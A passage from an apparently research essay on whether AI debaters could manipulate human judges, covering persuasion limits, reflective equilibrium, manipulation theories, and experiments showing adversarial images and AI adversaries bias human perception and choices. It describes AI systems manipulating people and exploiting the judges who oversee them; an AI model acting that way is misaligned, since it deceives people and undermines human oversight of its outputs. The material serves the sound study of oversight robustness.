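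A judge who refused to be persuaded would have kept their initial view of sterilization, whether they opposed or supported it. Irving and colleagues worried about this kind of stubborn judge. Debate needs selective resistance, meaning that judges resist unsound arguments more than sound ones.

### A limit on known strategies

Economists have worked out how far a persuader can move a listener who reasons perfectly and knows what the persuader is doing. In the main example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3, and the judge will convict if her estimate reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which tests to order and whom to question, but must report the result honestly.

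With no investigation, the judge always acquits. A perfect investigation would lead to a conviction in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does best with a deliberately blurred one, which always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants:

- All 30 guilty ones get an incriminating report.
- So do 30 of the 70 innocent ones.
- Half of the people with an incriminating report are therefore guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict all 60.

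The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation and still convicts 60% of defendants, although only 30% are guilty. The judge also gets no benefit from the investigation. Out of 100 defendants, the judge correctly convicts 30 and correctly acquits 40, and acquitting everybody would also have produced 70 correct verdicts.

No other design does better for the prosecutor. A perfect reasoner's probabilities must average out to the starting one, because evidence that could only ever point towards guilt would already have been included in it. If the judge convicts in a share *P* of cases, with a probability of guilt of at least 0.5 in each, then 0.5 × *P* cannot exceed 0.3, so *P* is at most 0.6. In general, for a starting probability *p* and a threshold *t*, the limit is

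*P* ≤ *p* / *t*.

The limit is the same however clever the persuader is, and it is strict for firmly held views. A judge who initially gives a claim a 1% probability, and accepts it only if that probability reaches 50%, will accept it at most 2% of the time.

### When the persuader supplies the interpretation

The courtroom judge has the great advantage of knowing what each possible result means. Lawyers, advertisers and politicians often compete to explain evidence that everyone has already seen. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) study this kind of persuasion in *Using Models to Persuade*. In their framework, a listener adopts a new interpretation if it makes the known facts more probable than the listener's own interpretation did.

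In one of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples, an investor assesses an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. If the chance of success has been the same throughout, the investor should give the next company a 57% chance of succeeding. The entrepreneur says that things changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, which raises the estimate to 80%. This track record has a probability of 8.3% if the entrepreneur's story is true and 1.7% if the chance of success never changed. The investor therefore adopts the story, even though in the example the chance never changed.

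A limit still exists, but it is looser. The listener's new probability for any conclusion cannot exceed

starting probability / probability of the facts on the listener's own interpretation.

A version of the courtroom example shows how much this helps the prosecutor. Suppose a forensic test can come out as A or B, and the judge correctly believes that both results are equally likely whether or not the defendant is guilty. The result is A, and the prosecutor claims that guilty people always get an A and innocent people get one with probability 3/7. This claim gives an A a probability of 0.6, compared with 0.5 on the judge's own view, so the judge adopts it, concludes that guilt has a probability of 0.5, and convicts. If the result had been B, the prosecutor would have made the same claim about B, so the judge convicts every time. The 60% limit held only because the prosecutor had to fix the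 meaning of each result in advance.

Complicated evidence weakens the limit further, because any particular set of details is improbable under the listener's own interpretation. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that if there is enough ambiguous evidence and the listener is open to any interpretation, a persuader can produce any belief that the unambiguous evidence doesn't rule out. Keeping the persuader ignorant of the evidence may not solve the problem. Aina's *Tailored Stories* studies a persuader who doesn't know what evidence the audience will see but can supply several interpretations beforehand.

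Competition between persuaders restores some resistance. The interpretation that fits best makes the facts unsurprising, and unsurprising facts give people little reason to change their minds. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model of a trial, a juror who is open to any interpretation and hears skilled lawyers on both sides reaches the same verdict as without the disputed evidence. In a debate, this effect would protect the judge from a dishonest debater, but it would also make an honest debater's evidence useless unless it was too clear to reinterpret.

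Both models apply only partly to values, because they concern beliefs about facts, such as guilt, and hold the listener's goals fixed. Kamenica and Gentzkow explicitly rule out changing what the listener gains or loses from each choice. An argument that makes a judge care less about older patients does something very similar, so their limit on persuasion doesn't apply to it. The limit does apply to an argument about how often older patients recover, provided the judge knows how the debater selected the data.

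A judge who is unsure about ethics could treat "age should count" as a claim with a probability and update on moral arguments in the same way. But the courtroom judge knew the investigation would incriminate three innocent people in seven, whereas nobody knows the error rate of moral arguments.

Persuasion by interpretation has a closer moral counterpart, in which the judge's past verdicts are the evidence and the debater offers a principle to explain them. More than one principle can explain saving a child before a 70-year-old, so a debater can propose whichever one supports its answer about a middle-aged patient. How far a debater could sway the judge this way depends on what the debater cannot change. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that a persuader cannot change the listener's starting beliefs, and show that one who could also choose those beliefs could produce any belief at all. The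 equivalent for a moral judge would be the judge's starting values, and people disagree about whether argument can change those.

### Only human persuaders

All the historical evidence for resistance comes from humans trying to persuade other humans. The interrogators in Korea, the canvassers in Ohio and the cranks Alexander read could each try only a limited number of arguments, on people whose defences had evolved against human persuaders.

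That defence depends partly on consequences for the speaker. In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (2013), Sperber argues that people mostly tell the truth because listeners are on guard. Among people who meet again, a liar who gets caught can lose their reputation. An AI debater caught lying in training loses the reward for one round, and its next judge may not know about the lie. Developers could give judges each debater's record, but on moral questions they would have no agreed list of its false claims.

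The record of failed persuasion also can't show whether exploits have a ceiling, because a ceiling made almost no difference to small searches in the toy model. Studies of moral conviction can identify the attitudes that best resist ordinary persuasion, but testing those attitudes against a much larger search requires a stronger persuader, which researchers have had only since they began running trials with AI.

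## Whether a changed value can count as an error

The commenter who told Dai that he would be indifferent between two wholly alien situations also raised a more basic objection by asking how a value system could be misaligned with itself. An image classifier that labels bananas a crocodile is wrong because people can see that they are bananas, but a person's values are what AI developers are trying to match. He argued that human values might fall short of an objective morality, if one exists, but that developers should then align AI with that morality and not with anyone's values. He accepted that his own values were inconsistent and kept changing, but thought that these problems were different from misalignment.

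A judge might think that every patient has an equal claim to a ventilator until a debater persuades her to put the young first. On this view, her values have changed, but she has not made an error.

Dai replied that values behave almost at random outside familiar cases, and that it seems wrong to treat the random part as what someone really wants. The commenter answered that every basic value is arbitrary, because nothing further justifies it. Dai admitted that he had no definitive answer, but suggested that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value learned in childhood, or one with a deep philosophical justification, seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain. He thought that random extrapolations were more like the value caused by the cosmic ray.

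Most of this reply concerns alien cases, and choosing between two patients isn't one. The cosmic ray example is more useful here. It suggests that the cause of a change in values can make the change suspect, whatever the new value is.

The objection also allows for many ordinary errors. The commenter said he couldn't choose between spending on education and on healthcare, mainly because he couldn't predict the results. A misleading argument could give him false predictions. A judge who wants to save the most lives but accepts an invented survival rate has made a mistake by the judge's own standard.

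If no change in values can be an error, then none can be a correction either. Developers could still use debate to find out what judges value, but they couldn't hope to improve those values with it. Even then, a verdict could be wrong by misreporting what the judge values.

### Moral truth

If moral facts exist, an argument that moves a judge away from them has caused an error, even if the judge is content with the change. Whether moral facts exist is a question in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true.

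Nobody can score a debate by objective goodness. Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that people dispute whether any actions are objectively good, and that objective goodness can't yet be used as a training target in any case.

If there are moral truths, the values a judge starts with can be mistaken too. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* discusses arguments that natural selection shaped some human values in a way that discredits them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* gives an example from the philosopher Peter Singer. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but would not push someone off a footbridge to stop it. Singer thinks this is because humans evolved in a world where people could kill at close quarters but not by throwing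 a switch, and he sees no moral importance in that difference.

A debater could similarly argue that people want to save children first only because ancestors who protected children left more descendants. This might be a good reason to distrust the preference. But nearly every value has some evolutionary or cultural history, so debaters could use such an argument against almost anything the other side relies on. The judge would still have to decide which histories discredit a value.

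### What the judge would endorse on reflection

The definition of an adversarial input to moral judgment uses a different standard, namely what the judge would reject on full and calm reflection. The political philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of such reflection in 1971. In his account, people start from their considered judgments, the ones they make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. They then look for principles that would explain these judgments, and revise one or the other where the two conflict. In the more demanding "wide" version, they also consider rival principles and the arguments for and against them. They reach reflective equilibrium once their principles and judgments agree.

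Suppose a 70-year-old judge who might soon need a ventilator opposes giving young patients priority. Rawls would not count this as a considered judgment. Huang and colleagues asked older people to choose as if they didn't know their age, and on Rawls's view the resulting shift in their answers looks like the removal of a distortion. However, reflective equilibrium doesn't oblige anyone to accept that exercise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the exercise is useful only if it fits a person's judgments in wide reflective equilibrium. A judge who rejects it after careful thought has made no mistake by this standard.

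Irving and Askell define alignment in similar terms. They imagine helping a person avoid their biases, then giving them all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. An aligned AI would aim for the answer the person would give then. Irving and Askell doubt that this is well defined for real people, whose moral judgments come from a messy combination of brain processes in which reasoning has a limited role.

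They also expect people to go on disagreeing after reflection. In such cases they would like an AI to choose something acceptable to both sides, or to wait while people deliberate further. They concede that waiting doesn't always work, as when a car's brakes fail and the driver must swerve left or right, or when two patients need the same ventilator.

Reflection can also leave terrible views in place. A person could start from the considered judgment that killing at random is morally required and keep it through every revision. A judge who endorsed refusing ventilators to patients of one religion, and still did after reflection, would have made no error by this standard alone. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon replies that other people don't have to accept a view just because someone reached it conscientiously. They can look for the point where that person's reasoning departed from their own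 and ask who decided better. This is sensible, but it means the judge's own endorsement is no longer the only standard.

### When reflection can end in different places

Rawls conceded that the course of a person's reflection might affect where it ends. *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, a LessWrong comment from January 2013, suggests that a person may have several final equilibria, depending on the order in which they consider arguments. Or they may have none, because their conclusions keep changing as they revisit arguments. Alexander's conclusions kept changing in this way when he read Velikovsky and his critics, until he gave up judging the arguments for himself.

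Two judges with the same values could disagree about who should get a ventilator just because they considered the same cases in a different order. Suppose one judge first considers a child and a 70-year-old, and decides that the patient with more years ahead should have priority. This judge then considers two 30-year-olds, one of whom has a disability that will shorten her life, and adds an exception for disability. The other judge considers the two 30-year-olds first and concludes that remaining years should never count. This judge then accepts that the principle means tossing a coin between the child and the 70-year-old. Both positions are consistent, and neither judge has reasoned badly. In a debate, the debaters can influence which case the judge considers first.

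Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a computer model of reflective equilibrium with ten simulated reasoners. Each reasoner starts with a rule, made up of a typical case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. It then sorts a list of cases one at a time. When its intuition about a case conflicts with its rule, it can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, choose a new typical case or change the limit.

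Reasoners who had little in common at the start finished with close to ten different positions on average. Even with the same starting rule and intuitions, they could diverge, because each choice about how to handle a conflict affected later choices. They diverged more when they considered the cases in different orders.

Order may matter less to a careful person than it does in the model. The model's reasoners never reopen a case after accepting or rejecting it, whereas Rawls's method allows people to revise anything. They also never talk to one another, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect they would agree much faster if they did.

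The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that the difficulty goes beyond order. He imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. It is unclear whether ideal reflection should include reading it. Afterwards the altruist would say that the book had revealed a better way to live, but a victim of brainwashing might say much the same. Carlsmith considers three ways to decide which kind of reflection should count, and finds problems with all of them:

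- *Give the person full information.* A being that knew everything would be so unlike the original person that its preferences might carry no authority for them. Facts alone also don't settle conflicts between values.
- *Use the kind of reflection the person approves of now.* People are often torn about this, and they can choose badly, for example by picking a method that locks in their current beliefs.
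- *Use the kind the person would approve of afterwards.* Someone who can brainwash people can probably also make them approve of the brainwashing.

The problem with relying on a judge's later approval is the most serious one for debate. Developers cannot check a verdict just by asking the judge to confirm it, because a superhuman debater that can change the verdict may also be able to change how the judge feels about having been persuaded.

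One reply is that most reasonable ways of reflecting may eventually reach the same conclusions, though nobody knows whether they do. A more modest reply is that they need to agree only on some things. Carlsmith's possible ideal selves might disagree about a lot, but he expects that no plausible one would want to spend its resources on eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him. Refusing ventilators to patients of one religion is probably an error in this sense for most judges, because few ways of reflecting on ordinary values would lead them to approve of it. The age rule is less clear, because a judge might accept it after one way of reflecting and reject it after another.

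For questions like the age rule, Scanlon allows that two conflicting equilibria can be equally justified. Carlsmith concludes that people sometimes have to choose what to value, and partly create their values by choosing. A debater that steers this choice then has great influence over the judge, even if neither answer would be an error.

### Manipulation as a defect of process

Philosophers who study manipulation ask how an influence works, and a persuader can manipulate someone into a good answer. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, major revision March 2026) describes several competing accounts of manipulation.

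On one account, manipulation is influence that people don't notice and could not easily notice. This fits deception but not guilt trips or nagging, which are hard to miss. On another account, manipulation is trickery. The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires, attention or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, attention falls short if it dwells on something less relevant, and an emotion falls short if it does not suit the situation. In 2025 Noggle extended the idea to pressure, which he thinks works by getting people to act against their better judgment. On this broader theory, all manipulation works by inducing a mistake.

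A debater who invents a survival rate clearly manipulates the judge in Noggle's sense. But suppose the debater describes the child's last birthday party at length and says nothing about the older patient except their blood pressure. Whether the judge then pays too much attention to the child's youth depends on how much youth should count, which is what the debaters disagree about. Noggle's theory therefore works well for false claims, but when a debater appeals to emotion or directs the judge's attention, applying it requires an answer to the moral question under debate.

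Claudia Mills avoids this problem by defining a manipulator as someone who offers reasons he knows to be bad while presenting them as good. This describes a cynical human advocate, but an AI that has learned only which arguments win may have no opinion about whether they are good. Michael Klenk's account fits such a system better, because it treats manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the influencer disregards whether a method reveals reasons to the target.

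Training that rewards only winning seems negligent in this way. Supporters of debate could reply that the opponent makes up for this negligence, because a debater with bad reasons will lose to one who exposes them. That reply depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, and whether misleading by emphasis is also harder than exposing it, even though the opponent has no false statement to refute.

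A verdict can be right even if the judge was manipulated into it. A judge might approve the age rule because a debater described the birthday party, and still approve it after years of reflection. But once the manipulation was proven, the developers would no longer have good grounds for trusting the verdict, and a training method that rewarded debaters for winning such verdicts would teach them to manipulate judges in the same way.

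Researchers could test the hidden-influence account by explaining to a random half of the judges how the birthday story was likely to affect them, then comparing the two groups' verdicts. If the story no longer swayed judges who understood how it worked, its influence had depended on their not noticing it.

### Invariance

Another standard is consistency. A verdict should not depend on anything that the judge agrees is irrelevant. If *J*(*c*) is the judge's verdict on a case *c*, and *T* is a change in presentation that the judge considers irrelevant, then

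*J*(*T*(*c*)) = *J*(*c*).

For example, suppose people must decide whether a younger or an older patient gets a ventilator. A doctor can tell them that 80% of patients like the older one survive on a ventilator, or that 20% die. Most people would agree that the wording should not affect their choice. If researchers assign the wording at random, and 60% of one group choose the younger patient compared with 40% of the other, then at least 20% of people would answer differently depending on the wording. If only one answer is right for each of these people by their own standards, each must be wrong under one of the wordings. Averaged over both wordings, at least 10% of all answers are therefore errors.

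Researchers can establish this minimum without knowing which verdicts are wrong. They only need to ask the judges which features they consider irrelevant before showing them a persuasive presentation that could influence their answer. Psychologists have run many experiments of this kind on the framing and order of moral cases.

The calculation assumes that each judge has a right answer. Someone who finds the two patients' claims exactly equal could let the wording break the tie without making an error, although developers would then learn little about that person's values from the verdict.

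An invariance test also misses any error that a judge makes consistently. A judge who always refused ventilators to patients of one religion would pass. The test cannot settle whether age should count, since the judges don't agree that age is irrelevant. It doesn't cover most arguments either, because the debater presents them as relevant.

### The same persuader on both sides

Researchers can use a symmetry test on arguments. They take judges with the same starting views and randomly assign the same persuader to argue for the age rule with some and against it with the others. If the persuader wins over both groups about equally well, the verdicts show little beyond which side the persuader argued.

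Suppose 70% of judges approve the rule after hearing the case for it, and 30% approve it after hearing the case against. If no judge moves away from the persuader's side, then 30% approve the rule either way, 30% reject it either way, and 40% follow the persuader. Someone who learned only that a judge had approved the rule could guess that the persuader had argued for it and be right 70% of the time, but would have no more reason than before to accept the rule. Experiments with chatbots have used this two-sided design on moral questions.

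This test answers the commenter's objection without assuming any moral facts. Even if a judge's new value cannot be wrong in itself, the judge would have adopted the opposite value if the persuader had been assigned the other side. Developers who wanted to know what the judge valued before the conversation would therefore learn little from either verdict.

However, a large gap between the groups doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly, because each group hears different considerations, some of which may be good. Someone who learns only about fair innings and someone who learns only how age limits could demean older people may reasonably move in opposite directions. One-sided persuasion therefore makes judges look more exploitable than they might be in a debate, where they hear both sides.

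A fairer version would use two debaters of unequal skill. Every judge would hear both positions, but the stronger debater would defend the age rule before half the judges and attack it before the other half. If the stronger debater usually won on both sides, the verdicts would reflect debating skill.

Even this version can miss an exploit that is available to only one side. If two copies of the same AI model debated each other, they would be equally skilled. Yet the side defending the child might have an unfair advantage if pictures of sick children swayed judges in ways they would later reject. That side would win whichever copy argued for it, so the verdicts would seem to be based on the merits.

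### Standards that experiments can apply

Researchers who disagree completely about metaethics can still run invariance and symmetry tests together, because both tests compare judges under randomly assigned conditions. They can also check a debater's factual claims against medical data and count the verdicts that depended on false claims.

Researchers can apply reflective endorsement only approximately. A few weeks after the debate, they could tell the judges how the debater had selected its arguments, show them the best replies in a random order, and let them revise their verdicts. The debater should have no part in this stage. If many judges changed their minds, and more often than judges who had never met the debater, this would be evidence that the debate had misled them. If the judges kept their verdicts, they might have learned something from the debate or might still be under the debater's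 influence.

No experiment can compare a verdict with moral truth or with the result of unlimited reflection. Researchers also have to agree on how much a patient's youth should matter before they can use Noggle's account to classify an emotional appeal about the age rule as manipulation.

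## Whether human perception has adversarial examples

Vision researchers can avoid most of these disputes because people agree about what an ordinary photograph shows. If a small change to a picture of bananas makes someone report a crocodile, that person has made an error, whichever view of metaethics is correct. Experiments on vision and simple choices are therefore the clearest way to test Dai's suggestion that human minds have adversarial examples.

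An attack can succeed to three different degrees:

- *Bias.* Over many trials, people lean towards the attacker's answer, though the attack may hardly ever change what they believe they see.
- *Error.* People give a wrong answer that they would not otherwise have given.
- *Arbitrary control.* The attacker chooses any answer in advance and gets it, starting from almost any input.

Attacks on image classifiers regularly make them output whatever label the attacker chooses. A debater with that much control over a judge could win either side of any question, but one who could only bias the judge would benefit mainly in close cases.

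### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos fooled ResNet-50 with an altered version of the banana photograph, but they believe that nobody can fool a person in the same way. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that changing each pixel by at most 1% of the brightness range will never make people see the bananas as a crocodile. They argue that people recognize objects mainly by shape, and that such small changes cannot move an object's outline. Many networks rely more on texture. If a picture shows a cat's shape covered in elephant skin, people usually call it a cat, while networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, tend to classify it as an elephant.

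Wichmann and Geirhos also describe an experiment that could prove them wrong. People would look straight at the altered picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and choose between "banana" and "crocodile". If they chose "crocodile" despite the 1% limit, the conjecture would be false. The conjecture is only about arbitrary control, so evidence of bias or occasional errors doesn't refute it.

### Brief glimpses

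An attacker cannot get gradients from a brain, but an image built to fool several neural networks often fools another network too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested whether such images also fool people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They designed each change to an image to fool ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each network that imitated how human vision blurs away from the centre of gaze.

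The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing random patterns. They then chose between two labels: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. The attack could change each pixel by up to 32 of the 255 brightness levels, or about 13%, which is enough to notice.

Any visible noise might cause mistakes, so Elsayed and colleagues added two controls. In one, they flipped the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture. This kept the amount and type of noise the same but broke its alignment with the image. The flipped pattern changed the answers of two further networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, whereas the attacks succeeded against those networks 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more mistakes with the attack than with the flipped pattern.

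In the other control, the picture showed neither option. People choosing between "cat" and "dog" might see an aeroplane that the researchers had altered to look like a dog to the networks. People chose the label the alteration targeted more than half the time for all three pairs of labels. Poor image quality wouldn't explain this preference, because both answers were wrong.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of the same design and size, in which the attack raised the error rate by an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the flipped pattern. This is evidence that the attack causes errors as well as bias, but the participants were under severe time pressure. Wichmann and Geirhos point out that people got only about 75% of the unaltered pictures right, when guessing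 would give 50%. The labels in each pair were also closely related, so the experiment did not test whether an attack could make broccoli look like a spider.

Viewers with unlimited time generally named the altered pictures correctly. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. The brain's many feedback connections, which the networks lacked, may make unhurried people harder to fool. Or unhurried people may have weaknesses of their own that attacks designed on such simple networks cannot exploit. If the second explanation is right, better models of human vision should make stronger attacks possible.

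### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced the changes to between 2 and 16 brightness levels. In one experiment, people saw two nearly identical versions of the same photograph, for example of an omelette. The researchers had altered one version to make networks call it a cat and the other to make networks call it a truck. The researchers sometimes asked which picture was more like a cat and sometimes which was more like a truck. People's choices changed with the question, so they were not just picking the clearer picture. Each of the three main experiments of this kind had about 390 participants.

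With changes of 2 levels, within the 1% limit of the crocodile conjecture, people chose the attacker's picture 52% of the time. A network that the attack had not been designed on chose it 85.3% of the time. People still saw the omelette, and even with changes of 16 levels, they made few mistakes when asked to name single pictures.

This effect biases people's choices without causing errors. It adds 20 choices per 1,000, and it appeared only because nothing else in the pictures helped to answer the question. The closest moral case would be a judge who finds the two sides evenly balanced. Such a small effect would rarely decide a particular debate, but an optimizer trained on a very large number of verdicts could still learn to use it.

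The people affected would probably not know. According to Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, participants typically felt that their choices were arbitrary. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, tested distorted voice commands that a speech recognizer could decode but that listeners in an earlier study had been unable to write down. In five experiments with 100 people each, listeners given easier tasks could tell the commands from the same recordings played backwards, complete familiar phrases and answer simple sums. People can therefore take in more than they are able to report. A judge's statement that the story of a child's birthday party made no difference to the verdict is weak evidence that it made none.

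Researchers have also tested whether people can guess how a machine will label an image. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people's guesses matched the machine's labels more often than chance for five types of image, including television static and photographs of ordinary objects. But a person can guess that a machine will label a patch of static as a particular animal without seeing that animal in it.

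Even the agreement may depend on which images and answers were chosen. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argue that participants made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of answers. When their experiments controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell nearly to chance.

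### Larger changes that people do see

The best evidence that attackers can choose what people see comes from Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023). They designed attacks on adversarially trained networks. Patterns that mean nothing to people can fool an ordinary network, but adversarial training removes many of these weaknesses, so an attack on the trained network has to use features that people also respond to.

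Gaziv and colleagues showed 119 people recruited online each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose from nine labels, such as dog, frog, bird and crab. With the largest changes in the main tests, about 90% of answers no longer named the animal in the original photograph. When the researchers chose a target animal in advance, people picked it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Attacks designed on an ordinary network had almost no effect, and neither did blending in a real photograph of the target animal within the same limit on the size of the change.

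The method also worked on photographs collected from the internet and social media, so it did not depend on picking ambiguous images. People chose the target 55% of the time for these photographs. Longer viewing, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference to how often the attacks disrupted people's answers.

These results come close to arbitrary control, at least over nine kinds of animal. Whether they threaten the crocodile conjecture depends on the size of the changes. Each picture had 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Gaziv and colleagues measured the size of a change by squaring the change to each value, adding the squares and taking the square root:

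‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ₁₅₀₅₂₈²)

If every value changes by the full range, the size is √150,528, or about 388, so a 1% change to every value has a size of about 3.9. No attack within the conjecture's limit can be larger than 3.9.

| Size of change | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 | Typical attacks on machines |
| 3.9 | The most that the crocodile conjecture allows |
| 9 | The best attack gets people to choose the target more than 10% of the time |
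| 30 | People choose the target about 60% of the time |
| 130 | The typical distance between two natural photographs |

The successful attacks were therefore nearly eight times too large to refute the conjecture. Still, random noise only begins to affect what people see at a size of roughly 30, so a search guided by a good model found changes far more disruptive than noise of the same size.

It is less clear that the viewers were wrong. Elsayed and colleagues could tell that their attack fooled people, rather than turning the picture into a picture of something else, because viewers with unlimited time still saw the original object. An attack of size 30 might add a recognizable dog over the frog, and if people who look for as long as they like also see a dog, "dog" may be a reasonable answer. Elsayed and colleagues warned that anyone who fooled unhurried viewers would need a better standard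 of truth than human labels, a problem that researchers studying moral questions have from the start.

### Better models, stronger attacks

A later paper, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), still describes neural networks as far less robust than human vision, or at least vulnerable to changes that do not fool people.

The gap may differ when the attacked network processes images more as people do. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) examined attacks of up to 8 brightness levels, or about 3%, on a network that processes each image at several resolutions. When these attacks fooled the network, they "not infrequently" changed what people saw in a similar way. This observation came from looking through successful attacks, so it is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.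 People can also usually tell that something is wrong with a picture altered this much. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) found that people easily noticed attacks of 8 levels but rarely detected very small ones.

Researchers have also worked around the brain's lack of gradients. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from about ten sites in a macaque's visual cortex while the animal looked at photographs. Overnight, they fitted a network to these recordings and used it to design small changes to new photographs. The next day, they showed the monkey the original and altered versions.

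At one site, ordinary photographs produced between 54 and 294 electrical spikes per second, while the altered versions produced 514 on average. The changes were nearly invisible. The network overestimated the strength of the effects but was broadly right about which would be easiest to produce. It also predicted that no single change would work on every photograph, so the researchers designed a separate one for each.

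The experiment measured brain activity and did not test what the monkeys thought they saw, so it neither supports nor refutes the crocodile conjecture. It does show that a fitted model can be accurate enough for its gradients to be used in place of the brain's, which are unavailable.

### From seeing to choosing

The same strategy works on simple decisions. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, followed four steps:

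1. They recorded how people played a game that nobody was manipulating.
2. They trained a network to predict each player's next choice.
3. They trained a second AI system, the adversary, to steer that network towards chosen behaviour.
4. They let the adversary run the game for new people.

In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if their choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It tried to make players prefer one square, the target, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The 157 new players chose the target 70% of the time, although equal rewards might suggest 50%. The adversary assigned rewards to the target when a player was likely to choose it, and to the other square when the player was unlikely to see them.

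In another game, players had to press a key for a common signal and not press it for a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare signals appeared, and received no information about how each player was doing. It raised the average number of mistakes over 350 trials from 9.5 to 11.7 by placing more of the rare signals towards the end.

In the last game, which involved trust, a player received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could send some to the adversary. The amount sent tripled, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the final round. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary to equalize the two sides' earnings, and it produced a smaller gap than random repayments did. The same technique can therefore produce fair or unfair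 outcomes, depending on what the developers reward.

These experiments show bias and, in the key-pressing game, error, but not arbitrary control. A player who preferred the target square had not necessarily reasoned badly, because that square had produced a reward more often when the player tried it. The adversary controlled the evidence, much like a debater who selects which medical studies to mention. In a debate, however, an opponent could tell the judge about the evidence that was left out.

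The attack also needed a model of people in particular. The adversary trained against a network that imitated people reached 76.4% against that network and 70% against real players. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm reached only 58.1% against the same network.

More recently, George, Iyer and colleagues, in *Attractor Inversion*, replaced the predictive network used in these attacks with a much smaller one that researchers can interpret, and proposed a way to detect reward schedules designed to steer users. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied conversations instead of games. In their randomized trial with 233 people, AI systems with hidden aims swayed choices about purchases and personal conflicts. Systems given only a manipulative goal could do as well as those also given established psychological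 tactics.

*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) comes closest of these studies to a moral verdict. It modelled how people combine an AI's recommendation with the accompanying explanation, then altered only the explanations to push people into decisions biased against protected groups. The altered explanations influenced decisions, and people often noticed nothing unusual about them. Many of these people would presumably have rejected the bias if they had seen it as a general rule, but they judged one case at a time, which made the pattern hard to see. The study is therefore better evidence about judgments than about values.

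### What carries over to moral judgment

When developers train debaters against a model of human verdicts, the procedure resembles the one Dezfouli and colleagues used. How well the results transfer to people depends on the model. In vision, attacks on ordinary networks barely affected people, while attacks on adversarially trained ones affected them strongly. If arguments behave similarly, making an AI judge harder to fool could remove the tricks that work only on the model and leave debaters with those that also work on people. Researchers have shown this pattern for images but not for moral arguments.

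A model of moral judgment would also be harder to build. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that an adversary can push its model into situations missing from the original data, where the model predicts people's responses poorly. This protects people at first, because an attack based on false predictions is likely to fail. However, the researchers can record how people respond to the failed attack, retrain the model and try again. Developers who regularly collect new human verdicts on their debaters' arguments would be doing the same.

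The main reason to doubt that the results carry over is that judges have more time. The strongest effects on what people see come from pictures shown for less than a second, while a judge can take an hour or a week. But extra time helps a viewer because the bananas are still in the picture, and a second look can find them. A judge who rereads an argument may find a contradiction, but won't find the important considerations the debater left out.

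Even if the crocodile conjecture is true, it offers a moral judge little reassurance, because it covers only attackers limited to changes of 1%, and a debater can add whole new arguments. Debate is more like the experiments with large changes, in which people did report what the attacker wanted, but it was unclear whether they were wrong.

### A crocodile test for verdicts

For vision, researchers could run the experiment that Wichmann and Geirhos describe, using the best available models of human sight to design the attack. One reliable "crocodile" would refute the conjecture, while failed attacks would support it only as far as the models accurately predicted what people see.

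A moral version would start from cases on which nearly all judges agree, such as whether a hospital may refuse ventilators to patients of one religion. Researchers would choose a target verdict at random and search for arguments that lead a model of the judges to that verdict. They would allow only true statements and limit the length. New judges would then read the selected argument and an opponent's reply, with no time limit. A comparison group would read an argument for the same verdict, chosen at random from the drafts generated during the search.

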